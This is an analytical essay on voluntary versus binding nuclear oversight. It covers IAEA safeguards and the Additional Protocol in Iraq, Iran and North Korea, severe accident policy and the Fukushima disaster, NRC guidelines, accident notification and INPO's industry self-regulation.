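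Iraq had been legally bound throughout, and in July 1991 the agency's board found it in breach. Unlike on the earlier routine visits, inspectors now had intelligence about where to look and a right to go there, and they had that right only because Iraq had lost a war.

The declared material was not entirely safe either. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel and build one bomb with it, between inspections if necessary. The war interrupted the work, and the agency learned of the plan only in 1995, after the official who had run the weapons programmes defected. But Iraq turned to this fuel only as a last resort, having spent enormous sums to make its own material in secret. This suggests that the accounting did deter theft from declared stocks.

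### What the Additional Protocol changed

The IAEA already had one power that might have helped. Under an ordinary agreement, it could ask for a "special inspection" if a state's information was inadequate, but it had never used this power to demand access to an undeclared site. In 1992 the board confirmed that it could. The board also asked states to report new plants much earlier. The old rule required states to submit a plant's design, normally no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived, by which time a state could have built most of the plant. Under the new rule, known as modified Code 3.1, a state must report a plant as soon as it decides to build it.

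Other changes needed each state's consent, and the agency put them into the Additional Protocol of 1997. The protocol gives inspectors more to compare, because a state that accepts it must describe its nuclear research and its production of equipment such as centrifuge parts, even at sites with no nuclear material. If the state's plants contain far fewer centrifuges than its declared workshops could have made, inspectors can ask where the rest went. Krawec notes that the agency also compares states' declarations with its own findings and outside information. It has a database that collects news reports, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day.

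Environmental sampling, which the protocol allows well beyond declared plants, is especially hard to evade. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in single particles of dust. Scrubbing rarely removes every particle, and a particle of highly enriched uranium is hard to explain in a building that supposedly never held any.

South Korea is an encouraging case. In August 2004, a few months after its protocol took effect, it told the agency that its scientists had secretly enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium with lasers in 2000. The amount was trivial, but an ordinary stock check would probably have missed it.

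The protocol still does not let inspectors search a country at random. Inspectors need a lead, often from another government's intelligence or from satellite photographs, because nobody has a list of every building that might hide a centrifuge. It is also hard to judge how well the protocol deters cheating, because a government planning a secret programme has good reason not to accept it.

### The states that stay out

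States can refuse the protocol because it is a new agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires its members only to accept safeguards, and the agency set the standard terms for those safeguards in the early 1970s.

Some governments think the pressure to join is unfair. Hiroshima for Peace quotes the objection that countries without nuclear weapons should not have to accept extra duties while the nuclear powers fail to disarm. The same website reports that Brazil opposes making the protocol the standard for safeguards. Brazil also has secrets to protect, and in 2004 it hid parts of its centrifuges behind screens when inspectors came. Egypt has long resisted further commitments while Israel stays outside the treaty. South Africa, which has a protocol, wants every state to have one but agrees that joining should remain voluntary.

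Most states have still joined the protocol. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) gives figures that add up to 138 states with both an ordinary agreement and a protocol in force during 2025. Guinea and Somalia followed in 2026, making at least 140. India and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states also have protocols, but on different terms. The agency had concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of the 138 states, and was still working towards that conclusion for the other 63. In a state without the protocol, it can vouch only for the material the state has declared.

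Many of the states without a protocol in force have little or no nuclear material. At the end of 2024 the more important ones included Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria, as well as Algeria, which had signed a protocol in 2018 but not brought it into force. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert that Syria had never declared and inspectors had not known about. The IAEA later judged that it was very likely a nuclear reactor.

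### Iran turns the protocol on and off

Iran has twice applied the protocol and then dropped it, so its case shows more directly than most what inspectors can see with and without it.

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a large enrichment plant under construction at Natanz. Iran had not yet accepted the rule on early notice, so its silence about the plant was not in itself a breach. Inspectors then found that Iran had breached its obligations by secretly importing uranium from China in 1991 and experimenting with it. Under pressure from European governments, Iran signed the protocol on 18 December 2003 and began applying it voluntarily. Over the next two years inspectors visited centrifuge workshops and other places they could not have entered under the ordinary agreement.

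Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2006, after the IAEA's board voted to report it to the Security Council. Inspectors could still measure uranium at Natanz, but without access to the centrifuge workshops they could not tell how many centrifuges Iran was making. The IAEA soon warned that its knowledge of the programme was shrinking. In September 2009 Iran disclosed a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, a few days before the American, British and French leaders made it public. Western intelligence services had already found it. Inspectors might also have found it if the protocol had still applied. Without the protocol, Iran could have built centrifuges for Fordow without the IAEA noticing that any were missing.

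Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran began provisionally applying the protocol again in January 2016 and accepted extra monitoring of centrifuge production. In 2020, after months of refusal, it let inspectors into two undeclared sites that they had named. Crisis Group reported at the time that inspectors took environmental samples at the first site during a visit under the protocol. Samples from several such sites contained traces of uranium that Iran never explained to the agency's satisfaction. On 12 June 2025 the board found that Iran's failure to cooperate over these undeclared materials and sites breached its ordinary safeguards agreement, which was binding. The access Iran had given under the protocol helped to show this breach.

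By then Iran had ended that access. The United States had left the deal in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran stopped applying both the protocol and the rule on early notice. The IAEA reported that from then on it received no updated declarations under the protocol, made no short-notice visits to undeclared places and had no access to the workshops where Iran made and tested centrifuges. Its checks on declared uranium continued and worked well. When war began in June 2025, the agency estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at 440.9 kilograms, and it had verified all but 8 kilograms of that. The stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

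### After the bombing

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to an immediate visit. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and American aircraft joined in on 22 June. The agency cancelled the visit and stopped its inspections as soon as the bombing began, and it withdrew its staff for their safety. Eight months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was.

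Inspectors began to return at the end of August 2025, but only to sites that the attacks had missed. An agreement reached in Cairo on 9 September would have covered the bombed sites as well. But Britain, France and Germany had asked in late August for UN sanctions to be restored, and the sanctions took effect on 28 September. After the agency's board voted to criticise Iran again in November, Iran declared the Cairo agreement over. By February 2026 the agency was relying on commercial satellite photographs. These showed regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles were carrying.

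The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped again. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records only one visit in the following three months, to the Bushehr power station. Inspectors returned there in September but went nowhere else. That month the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the council is unlikely to act because Russia and China, which voted against the move, can veto any action there.

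Iran is in breach of its duties, but it argues that it cannot open bombed sites safely or carry on as normal under threat of further attack, and the IAEA has itself called the situation unprecedented. The agency answers that a state may not make its duties conditional on threats going away. Whichever side is right, nobody outside Iran can now account for the uranium. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms of the 60 per cent material remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. In November 2026 it said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some material, according to the Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, but it did not accuse Iran of doing so.

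Iran may also leave the treaty. Later that month, the head of the Iranian parliament's security committee said that withdrawal bills were ready and that parliament could pass one quickly if the leadership decided to leave, according to Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО* (2026).

### North Korea gets caught and leaves

North Korea is the only country to have announced its withdrawal from the treaty so far, and inspectors had caught it cheating a decade earlier. It joined in 1985 but did not bring a safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium once, in 1990. The inspectors, who had learned from Iraq, wiped surfaces in the laboratory and analysed the dust. Plutonium slowly turns into americium, so they could measure its age. The samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium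 several times, so it probably had more than it admitted. American satellite photographs pointed to two hidden waste stores where inspectors might have found out how much it had.

In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of both stores. North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The agency's board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which only called on it to reconsider, with China abstaining. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In spring 1994 it removed the fuel from its Yongbyon reactor without letting inspectors set aside the rods that would have shown how much plutonium it had made.

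Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, a political bargain with the United States rather than a treaty, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The binding agreement had not achieved this. IAEA inspectors lived at Yongbyon and monitored the freeze, which held for eight years. But North Korea was meanwhile pursuing enrichment elsewhere, with help from the Khan network, and the inspectors at Yongbyon had no means of seeing it.

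The bargain collapsed after American officials confronted North Korea about enrichment in October 2002. In December North Korea broke the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced again that it was leaving the treaty. It claimed that it needed to give only one day's notice because it had already used 89 days of the notice period in 1993. The board referred the case to the Security Council again, and the council expressed concern but took no action. The council imposed its first nuclear sanctions in October 2006, five days after North Korea tested a bomb.

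Inspectors returned in 2007 under another deal, and North Korea expelled them again in April 2009. In 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a hall at Yongbyon with what it said were 2,000 working centrifuges. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists readiness to return "if and when requested" among the agency's aims.

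## What happened when reactor safety measures were left to the operators?

In the 1990s, regulators in Japan and the United States left safety measures for severe accidents to the companies that ran the reactors. Severe accidents damage the reactor core and go beyond what the plant's designers allowed for. Binding rules already covered a list of foreseeable accidents, such as a burst cooling pipe. Engineers had taken severe accidents more seriously since the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 and the explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986.

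On 28 May 1992, Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, which wrote the government's safety guidelines, set its policy on further reactor safety measures. The commission assumed that Japanese reactors were already safe and asked operators to prepare the measures voluntarily, according to Hirano (2011), in *The Circumstances of Severe Accident Measure Implementation and “The Residual Risk”*. A year earlier, a commission panel had argued that operators should rely on their own expertise and that the authorities need not regulate the details. In July 1992 the trade ministry, which licensed the plants, asked each company to assess its reactors and propose improvements.

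The ministry then narrowed its request in talks with the companies. It had first wanted every plant to be able to vent steam from the containment (the airtight shell around the reactor) and control hydrogen, an explosive gas that overheated fuel gives off. It eventually accepted that companies would add these measures only where their own risk assessments showed a benefit. The assessments covered internal causes such as failed pumps and operators' mistakes. On earthquakes, the ministry asked only for research. The companies proposed their measures in March 1994 and finished putting them in place in May 2002.

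Leaving out earthquakes and floods made the reactors look safer than they were. Suppose a reactor has two emergency generators, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. But a flood can ruin both at once. The Japanese plan for a blackout was to repair a generator or draw power from a neighboring reactor, which would not work if every reactor on the site lost power together.

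The binding rules had much the same gap. The commission's design guideline covered only short blackouts, and its commentary instructed designers to ignore long ones on the assumption that workers would soon restore a power line or a generator (Committee on Prevention of Severe Accidents at Nuclear Power Plants, *Proposal Strategy and Policy on Nuclear Safety for No-More Severe Accidents*, 2013). The industry helped keep this gap in place. In 1992 a commission working group found no need to prepare for a long loss of power, and its report included text written by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), as The Japan Times revealed in *Watchdog let utilities justify omitting nuclear plant power supply safety steps* (2012).

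### The falsified inspection records

TEPCO ran three nuclear plants, including Fukushima Daiichi. In August 2002 the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), a new regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power, announced that the company had falsified safety records. TEPCO had listed 29 suspect records about cracks or signs of cracks in 13 reactors, according to The Japan Times' *Koizumi, Hiranuma blast Tepco over alleged nuclear hazard coverup* (2002). Most of the records dated from the late 1980s and early 1990s.

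The records came from "self-imposed" inspections, which TEPCO carried out in addition to those the law required. The company later judged its conduct inappropriate in 16 of the 29 cases. In one of them, inspections at Fukushima Daiichi in 1993, 1995 and 1996 found cracks in a core shroud, the steel cylinder around the fuel. TEPCO admits in *Cases where inappropriate actions were identified* that it left the cracks out of its Japanese-language reports and did not tell the ministry, though an English-language report did mention signs of cracks.

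The ministry was slow to act after an inspector who had worked for General Electric, a contractor at the plant, alerted it in 2000, and officials passed his name to TEPCO. NISA eventually concluded that none of the 29 cases had seriously affected safety. According to TEPCO's own account in the trade magazine *Modern Power Systems*, maintenance staff had mainly wanted to finish inspections and restart the reactors on schedule. Several of the company's leaders resigned. TEPCO had to shut down reactors for new checks, and by the summer of 2003 the Tokyo region was close to a power shortage, according to Hanaoka's *Social acceptance of nuclear power generation*.

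TEPCO cheated on compulsory inspections as well as these voluntary ones, so the cheating can't be blamed only on their voluntary status. In 2007 the company admitted to falsifying technical data nearly 200 times between 1977 and 2002, including data for inspections required by law. It was likely to escape punishment because the limitation period had run out, according to Dawn's *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N-plants*.

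Parliament tightened the law in December 2002, requiring operators to record the results of their own regular inspections and raising penalties. According to Japan's Atomic Energy Commission (2007), NISA argued in April 2007 that the new system was working because nobody had reported any unlawful falsification since it began in October 2003. The system may have been working, but NISA and its predecessors had failed to notice 25 years of false data, so a few years without reports proved little.

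The reform also had an unintended effect on severe accident work. Before 2003, each plant went through a voluntary safety review about every ten years, in which outside experts looked at its risk assessments and severe accident measures. NISA made the review mandatory that year but left the risk assessments voluntary, partly because officials thought the methods were not ready to be written into law. It also stopped collecting and evaluating the assessments. *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a chapter of the government inquiry's 2012 report on Fukushima, reports that one official said he had been concerned about losing the chance to examine them. Hirano writes that efforts to extend severe accident measures to new dangers practically stopped.

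### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the power lines to Fukushima Daiichi. The three running reactors shut down automatically, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown and needs cooling for a long time. Diesel generators started, to run the pumps. Less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site, which stood 10 metres above sea level. Units 1, 2 and 4 lost all power, including battery power, and Unit 3 lost its last battery power two days later. The cores of Units 1 to 3 melted. Hydrogen explosions wrecked three reactor buildings, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

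The Fukushima Daiichi plant had too little backup power, too few backup pumps, and no workable plan for several reactors failing at once. A parliamentary commission interviewed 1,167 people for *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012). It found that diagrams were missing from the venting instructions, which workers had to follow by flashlight. TEPCO had not trained them to operate Unit 1's emergency condenser, a cooling system, without power. Some of the severe accident equipment was less robust than the ordinary equipment it was meant to back up.

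Better preparation would probably have made a large difference, though nobody can say how large. An air-cooled generator at Unit 6 survived, and workers used it to power Unit 5 as well. Neither core was damaged. The voluntary plan to borrow power from a neighbouring unit worked in this case because Unit 6 still had a working generator. More generators and switchboards on high ground might have saved the other reactors.

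The parliamentary commission also pointed to an American security order, issued after the attacks of 11 September 2001, that required plants to prepare for fires and explosions that destroy large areas. It thought the accident might have been preventable if NISA had passed these measures on to TEPCO and the company had adopted them. Training also mattered. Operators shut down a cooling pump at Unit 3 before they had another source of water ready, and the reactor went without water for more than six hours. The Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations' *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012) contrasts this with the nearby Fukushima Daini plant, where staff generally tested the alternative before switching, although their job was easier because they had outside power.

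TEPCO and NISA had some warning of the tsunami. In 2002 a government research body warned that a large tsunami earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off Japan's north-east coast, including off Fukushima. In 2008 TEPCO used this scenario in a trial calculation and got a wave of up to 15.7 metres at the plant. It asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the matter further but built no new defences. It reported the figure to NISA only four days before the disaster. NISA had known since 2006 that a wave reaching the level of the site could cut all power, but gave TEPCO no specific instructions.

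TEPCO estimated the chance of a tsunami larger than the plant was designed to withstand at about 1 in 10,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 250 over 40 years, and considered this acceptable. But a common international target for older reactors limits the chance of core damage from all causes combined to about 1 in 10,000 a year, so tsunamis alone could have accounted for most of that limit.

In TEPCO's defence, seismologists disagreed about the 2002 warning, and the government's own disaster council left that type of earthquake out of its planning. Hardly anyone expected a magnitude 9 earthquake. If the regulator had made tsunami defences compulsory in 2005, it might well have required a sea wall that was too low. A rule requiring backup power that could survive a flooded site would have depended much less on an accurate forecast.

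### Would binding rules have helped?

The parliamentary commission called the Fukushima accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It described regulatory capture, in which the companies had gained so much influence over their regulators that oversight had effectively stopped. Regulators asked operators what they wanted before introducing a rule. They also told operators to disregard long blackouts, then had the operators write the justification. The commission obtained the evidence for this only by using its legal power to demand documents, after NISA, the nuclear regulator, had failed to respond to several requests.

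The voluntary policy let the companies bargain with regulators. When regulators began moving towards binding rules on severe accidents in 2010, the power companies' federation lobbied hard to slow them down because it feared lawsuits and having to modify operating plants.

But a binding rule from the same regulator might not have achieved much. After the Nuclear Safety Commission revised its earthquake guidelines in 2006, NISA ordered companies to check their plants against them by June 2009. TEPCO privately moved the deadline to January 2016, and by March 2011 it had made none of the necessary reinforcements at Units 1 to 3. NISA knew that the work was needed but allowed the delay. Japan also had few rules on tsunamis, the danger that mattered most. When NRC staff compared Japanese and US regulations, they found no apparent Japanese guidance on them.

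Four major Japanese inquiries examined the Fukushima accident, including one by TEPCO, the plant's operator. *Lessons From Fukushima* (Lukner and Sakaki, 2013) reports that they largely agreed on the poor preparation and weak oversight, though TEPCO's differed on some points. TEPCO later withdrew many of its claims about who was responsible. The main technical dispute was whether the earthquake had damaged vital equipment before the tsunami arrived. The parliamentary commission thought this possible at Unit 1, while the government committee found it unlikely. The government committee said less about collusion and more about a "myth of safety", a shared belief that severe accidents could not happen in Japan.

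I would not treat Fukushima as a clean test of voluntary measures, then, because the binding ones around them were failing too.

### Japan's new rules and the "homework" complaint

A law passed in June 2012 extended regulation to severe accidents and created an independent Nuclear Regulation Authority, which replaced NISA that September. Its rules took effect in July 2013. Operators must now prepare for severe accidents, including those caused by natural disasters and terrorism, with measures such as mobile generators and pumps. The rules apply to both old and new reactors, and a reactor cannot restart until the authority has approved it. The first reactor restarted under these rules in August 2015.

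Some critics of these rules want more safety. Suzuki's *Creating the “shape of this country”*, the conclusion of a ten-year review of the accident, borrows the phrase "homework style" to describe the rules. The authority sets a task, the operator completes it, and both then regard the plant as safe. Executives told the reviewers that the requirements had improved safety to some extent, but that once a company met them, nobody saw much need to go further. Any danger the regulator overlooks remains unaddressed.

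Even before 2011, operators excused themselves by saying that they had met the government's standards, according to the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident, which produced the ten-year review. Suzuki sees the same thinking in a court's decision to clear TEPCO executives of criminal responsibility on the grounds that they could not have predicted such a large tsunami.

Suzuki also thinks the new authority has become so afraid of regulatory capture that it barely talks to operators. Its first chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, defended holding all discussions in public, arguing that companies could not then say anything improper. Suzuki replies that companies that have lost the public's trust can hardly argue in public for changing a rule, even a bad one. Both points have some merit, though the old regulators went wrong in closed meetings.

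Suzuki proposes keeping oversight mandatory rather than returning to the policy of 1992. The regulator would set a safety goal, each operator would work out how to meet it, and the regulator would check the result before granting a licence. This would give operators more freedom over the method, but it would require a regulator expert enough to judge many different plans.

### The American guidelines

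American operators wrote severe accident guidelines in the 1990s, and all had adopted them by the end of the decade. The guidelines cover what staff should do once a core is damaged, such as how to get water into the reactor and when to vent the containment. The NRC did not require the guidelines or include them in its routine inspections.

After Fukushima, the NRC had its resident inspectors examine the guidelines for all 104 operating reactors. It published the results on 6 June 2011:

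| What inspectors found | Share of plants |
|---|---|
| Guidelines in place | 100% |
| Copy in the technical support centre | 97% |
| Staff had received initial training | 92% |
| Copy in the control room | 89% |
| Copy in the emergency operations facility | 71% |
| Guidelines included in periodic emergency drills | 61% |
| Guidelines included in periodic reviews | 42% |

Nearly all operators had completed the one-time tasks, but they were much worse at recurring ones such as training and updating, which are easy to drop when nobody checks. Eric Leeds, who headed reactor regulation at the NRC, said he believed the plants were safe overall but was concerned about these gaps. The NRC's *Summary of Observations* describes the programme as inconsistent but adds that no single observation amounted to a significant safety problem.

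That same spring, inspectors found that a few plants had also not properly maintained the equipment and procedures required by the post-2001 security rules. Because these measures were mandatory rather than voluntary, the NRC could order the plants to correct the problems.

In July 2011, an NRC task force called the American system a "patchwork" of requirements and voluntary initiatives that had built up piece by piece (Miller, Cubbage and colleagues, 2011, *The Near-Term Task Force Review of Insights from the Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident*). Operators and inspectors did not give them all equal attention. The task force saw no imminent risk in letting plants run and thought an accident like Fukushima unlikely in the United States. But it wanted binding rules for extreme events, with industry initiatives helping to carry out the rules instead of replacing them.

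In 2013 the NRC's staff proposed a milder reform. One part would have made sure that operators carried out important voluntary initiatives and kept them up. The staff weakened their case by conceding in the NRC's *Detailed Discussion of Recommended Improvement Activities* that the public would be adequately protected without it. They expected only modest gains in safety.

The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2014) shows that the commissioners disagreed about the proposal. Allison Macfarlane, the chairman, accepted that voluntary action can deal with a problem faster than a new regulation, but she wanted the staff to check the most important initiatives, especially those the NRC had relied on in its own decisions. Kristine Svinicki voted against it. She thought that "overseeing voluntary initiatives" was close to a contradiction in terms, and that companies would volunteer less if each offer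 brought more inspectors. She also pointed out that the NRC already refused to accept an industry initiative in place of a rule essential for adequate protection.

Svinicki's worry about incentives is reasonable, but it is a weak reason for leaving the guidelines unchecked. The operators had already adopted them but had neglected their upkeep, and the NRC discovered this only by checking.

The argument from speed is better, and the response to Fukushima gives it some support. Companies began buying portable pumps and generators, under a programme called FLEX, before the NRC required them to. But the NRC could also act quickly. In March 2012, a year after the accident, it ordered every plant to be able to cope with a long loss of power, and reactors of designs similar to Fukushima's to have reliable vents. It took much longer, until 2019, to turn the power order into a general regulation.

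The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) noted that, at first, neither the order nor the industry's programme specifically required plants to protect their batteries, whose loss had left Fukushima's operators unable to read their instruments. One plant's basic FLEX plan assumed that the batteries would survive.

The severe accident guidelines stayed voluntary. In August 2015 the Commission rejected a staff proposal to require them. Under NRC rules, a new requirement for existing plants must normally improve safety substantially, by enough to justify its cost, and the staff could not show this with numbers. Instead, operators promised in writing to keep the guidelines up to date, and the NRC began checking the guidelines in its regular inspections. The NRC was then overseeing a voluntary measure, which was roughly the arrangement Svinicki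 had found so odd.

The 2019 regulation made the power-loss measures permanent. The commissioners voted three to two to drop a proposed requirement that plants protect the equipment against newly estimated floods and earthquakes. The majority preferred to deal with those dangers plant by plant.

### Reporting accidents to other countries

Voluntary arrangements also governed what a country told its neighbours after an accident. In January 1985 the IAEA published advisory guidelines on which events to report, and what information to share, when radioactive material might cross a border.

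The Chernobyl reactor exploded at 1.23 am on 26 April 1986. Soviet authorities evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat the next day without telling other countries. On the morning of 28 April, contamination on a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark power station in Sweden. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation, and Soviet officials at first denied knowing of any accident. The Soviet news agency issued a few sentences that evening, almost three days after the explosion.

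The Soviet Union had broken no reporting treaty, because no general one existed. Experts drafted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in four weeks that summer, states adopted it on 26 September, and it came into force a month later. A state that joins must promptly inform the IAEA and any country at risk when an accident may spread dangerous amounts of radiation across a border. It must give the time, place and likely cause, and keep the information up to date.

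It is hard to say whether this duty would have changed Soviet behaviour in April 1986, when the government was also withholding information from its own citizens. The convention has no inspectors and no penalties, and the country where an accident happens is the first to judge whether it is serious enough to report. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is still voluntary, although the five recognised nuclear powers said in 1986 that they would report those too.

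In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fission. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses spent fuel at its Mayak plant. Russia denied that Mayak was the source, and no country has admitted to the release. Russia is bound by the convention, but the amounts that reached other countries were too small to endanger health, so it may not have had a duty to report the release even if the scientists are right.

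## Did the American nuclear industry regulate itself successfully?

The best case for voluntary oversight in the nuclear record is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded in 1979 to inspect one another's plants. No law created INPO or requires utilities to join, but every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member.

The utilities acted because of the accident at Three Mile Island. On 28 March 1979 a reactor there lost its normal supply of cooling water, and a relief valve stuck open. The control panel led the operators to think the valve had closed. They cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Little radiation escaped, but public support for nuclear power fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 1979, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*.

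A similar valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators there caught the problem in time, but nobody made sure that the staff at Three Mile Island heard about it. After the accident, utilities saw that they needed to share such lessons, and that the worst-run plant in the country could ruin all of them. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's 1994 study of the industry in the years that followed, takes its title from that predicament.

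### How INPO works

INPO reviews each plant about every two years. Its teams include staff on loan from other utilities, and about 13,000 people had served this way by 2010, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. The teams watch people at work and compare what they see with the industry's best practice, which is meant to be a higher standard than the law. They then present their findings to the company's chief executive in person.

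INPO also grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session each year in which INPO shows the chief executives a ranking of all the plants. Executives whose plants rank near the bottom see the results in front of their peers.

The grades also affect insurance. Trout (2025) reports in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, covers only INPO members. Because the NRC requires reactor owners to carry property insurance, a utility that left INPO could put its licence at risk, which makes membership much less voluntary than it looks.

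Oversight of training similarly mixes private and public authority. A 1982 law directed the NRC to improve the training of plant staff. According to the NRC's *Task HF2*, the commission endorsed INPO's accreditation programme in 1985 instead of writing detailed rules, and sent observers with INPO's teams. A federal appeals court ruled in 1990 that the law required binding rules. The NRC issued one in 1993 but continued to rely on INPO's accreditation.

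INPO keeps its plant reports confidential, mainly so that staff will speak frankly. In the 1980s it also worried that publishing them would put pressure on the NRC to act on the findings. That is a weaker reason, since some of the findings may have deserved action. Campaigners who obtained INPO's reports on the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire complained that the reports described problems the NRC had never dealt with when licensing the plant.

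### Asleep at Peach Bottom

INPO's hardest test in its first decade was Peach Bottom, the Philadelphia Electric Company's two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's president, Zack Pate, later described the history in a letter that the company passed to the NRC.

In December 1984 INPO's team found that performance was declining and that managers were unwilling to confront poor work, and it told the chief executive. INPO came back early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", and in April 1986 he went to Philadelphia to complain privately about a mistake with the control rods. That October the plant's rating improved slightly, to a 4.

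The NRC also had warnings. In June 1985 one of its inspectors saw an operator who appeared to be asleep. A year later the agency criticised the plant's managers and proposed a fine. It had already imposed three fines for violations that involved staff errors, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). In November 1986 the NRC's chairman met the chief executive in private, much as Pate had done.

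The company then hired six engineers from General Electric to make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers reported what they saw to the company's managers, without result, and then went to the NRC. On 31 March 1987, a week after receiving the reports, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO later read the company's interviews with staff, in which staff described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

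INPO pressed much harder after the shutdown. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the company's board that the underlying problem was at head office and that the recovery plan would not produce lasting change. INPO rated the plant 5 again that autumn. When its team presented further criticisms in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him this when he had just reorganised.

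Pate sent his letter to the board committee on 11 January 1988. He called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and complained that nobody at head office seemed to have been held accountable for it. He also asked the company to give copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. The company's president, John Austin, sent the letter to the NRC on 29 January and resigned on 3 February, according to TMIA, a campaign group. The NRC let the plant restart in April 1989, after a two-year shutdown. By then it had found that 33 operators had slept or neglected their duties, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

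INPO was right about Peach Bottom from the start, and it traced the trouble to head office while the company was still blaming the operators. But the plant ran for more than two years after INPO's first warning, until the whistleblowers and the NRC stopped it. NEIL was entitled to INPO's evaluation reports throughout, but that didn't stop the plant either.

Pate's letter may have mattered a great deal, though the company already needed the NRC's permission to reopen when it arrived. INPO did add something the NRC might have missed. Pate had feared in August 1987 that the NRC would accept the company's first recovery plan. But the NRC also raised major concerns about that plan, and the company had to write another.

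### Did INPO make the plants better?

American reactors improved. In 1980 they generated about 56 per cent of what they could have produced by running at full power all year. This rose to about 58 per cent in 1985, 66 per cent in 1990 and 88 per cent in 2000. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. These figures mostly measure reliability, but a reactor that keeps shutting down unexpectedly often has poor maintenance or poorly trained staff.

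It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. After Three Mile Island the NRC demanded better instruments, control rooms and operator training, put resident inspectors at the plants and began publishing its own grades of the plants. In the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and companies that specialised in nuclear power bought up plants and had a strong incentive to keep them running.

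The timing of the rise in plant output doesn't particularly suggest that INPO caused it. Output hardly rose in INPO's first five years, when some members were still challenging its authority, according to slides from a 2011 talk at CSIS, a Washington think tank. Most of the gain came later. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 MIT model in which INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But INPO and the NRC both oversaw every American plant, so nobody can compare plants overseen by only one of them.

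The industry also had a very near miss at the Davis-Besse plant. In March 2002 workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The acid had been corroding the steel for years, and both INPO and the NRC had visited the plant during that time. The workers found the hole during an inspection that the NRC had pressed for.

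### Peer pressure or the regulator?

Admirers of INPO think it worked mainly because utilities feared one another's accidents. Devanney, a commentator who regards the NRC's inspectors as paper-pushers, traces this fear to the Price-Anderson Act, under which every reactor owner must help pay for a serious accident at anyone's plant. But in 1979 an owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor (Congress raised this to $63 million in 1988), so this liability can't have been the main motive then. Losing the public's permission to operate at all was a much bigger threat.

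INPO has advantages that a regulator would struggle to match. Ho Nieh, the NRC's current chair, told Camacho that its reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The experienced operators who carry them out know where to look, and they can criticise work that is legal but mediocre.

The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered a body like INPO for oil companies. The commission also thought that no government body could match the industry's expertise, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. But its co-chairman wanted any such organisation to be in addition to strong federal regulation, Claims Journal (2010) reported.

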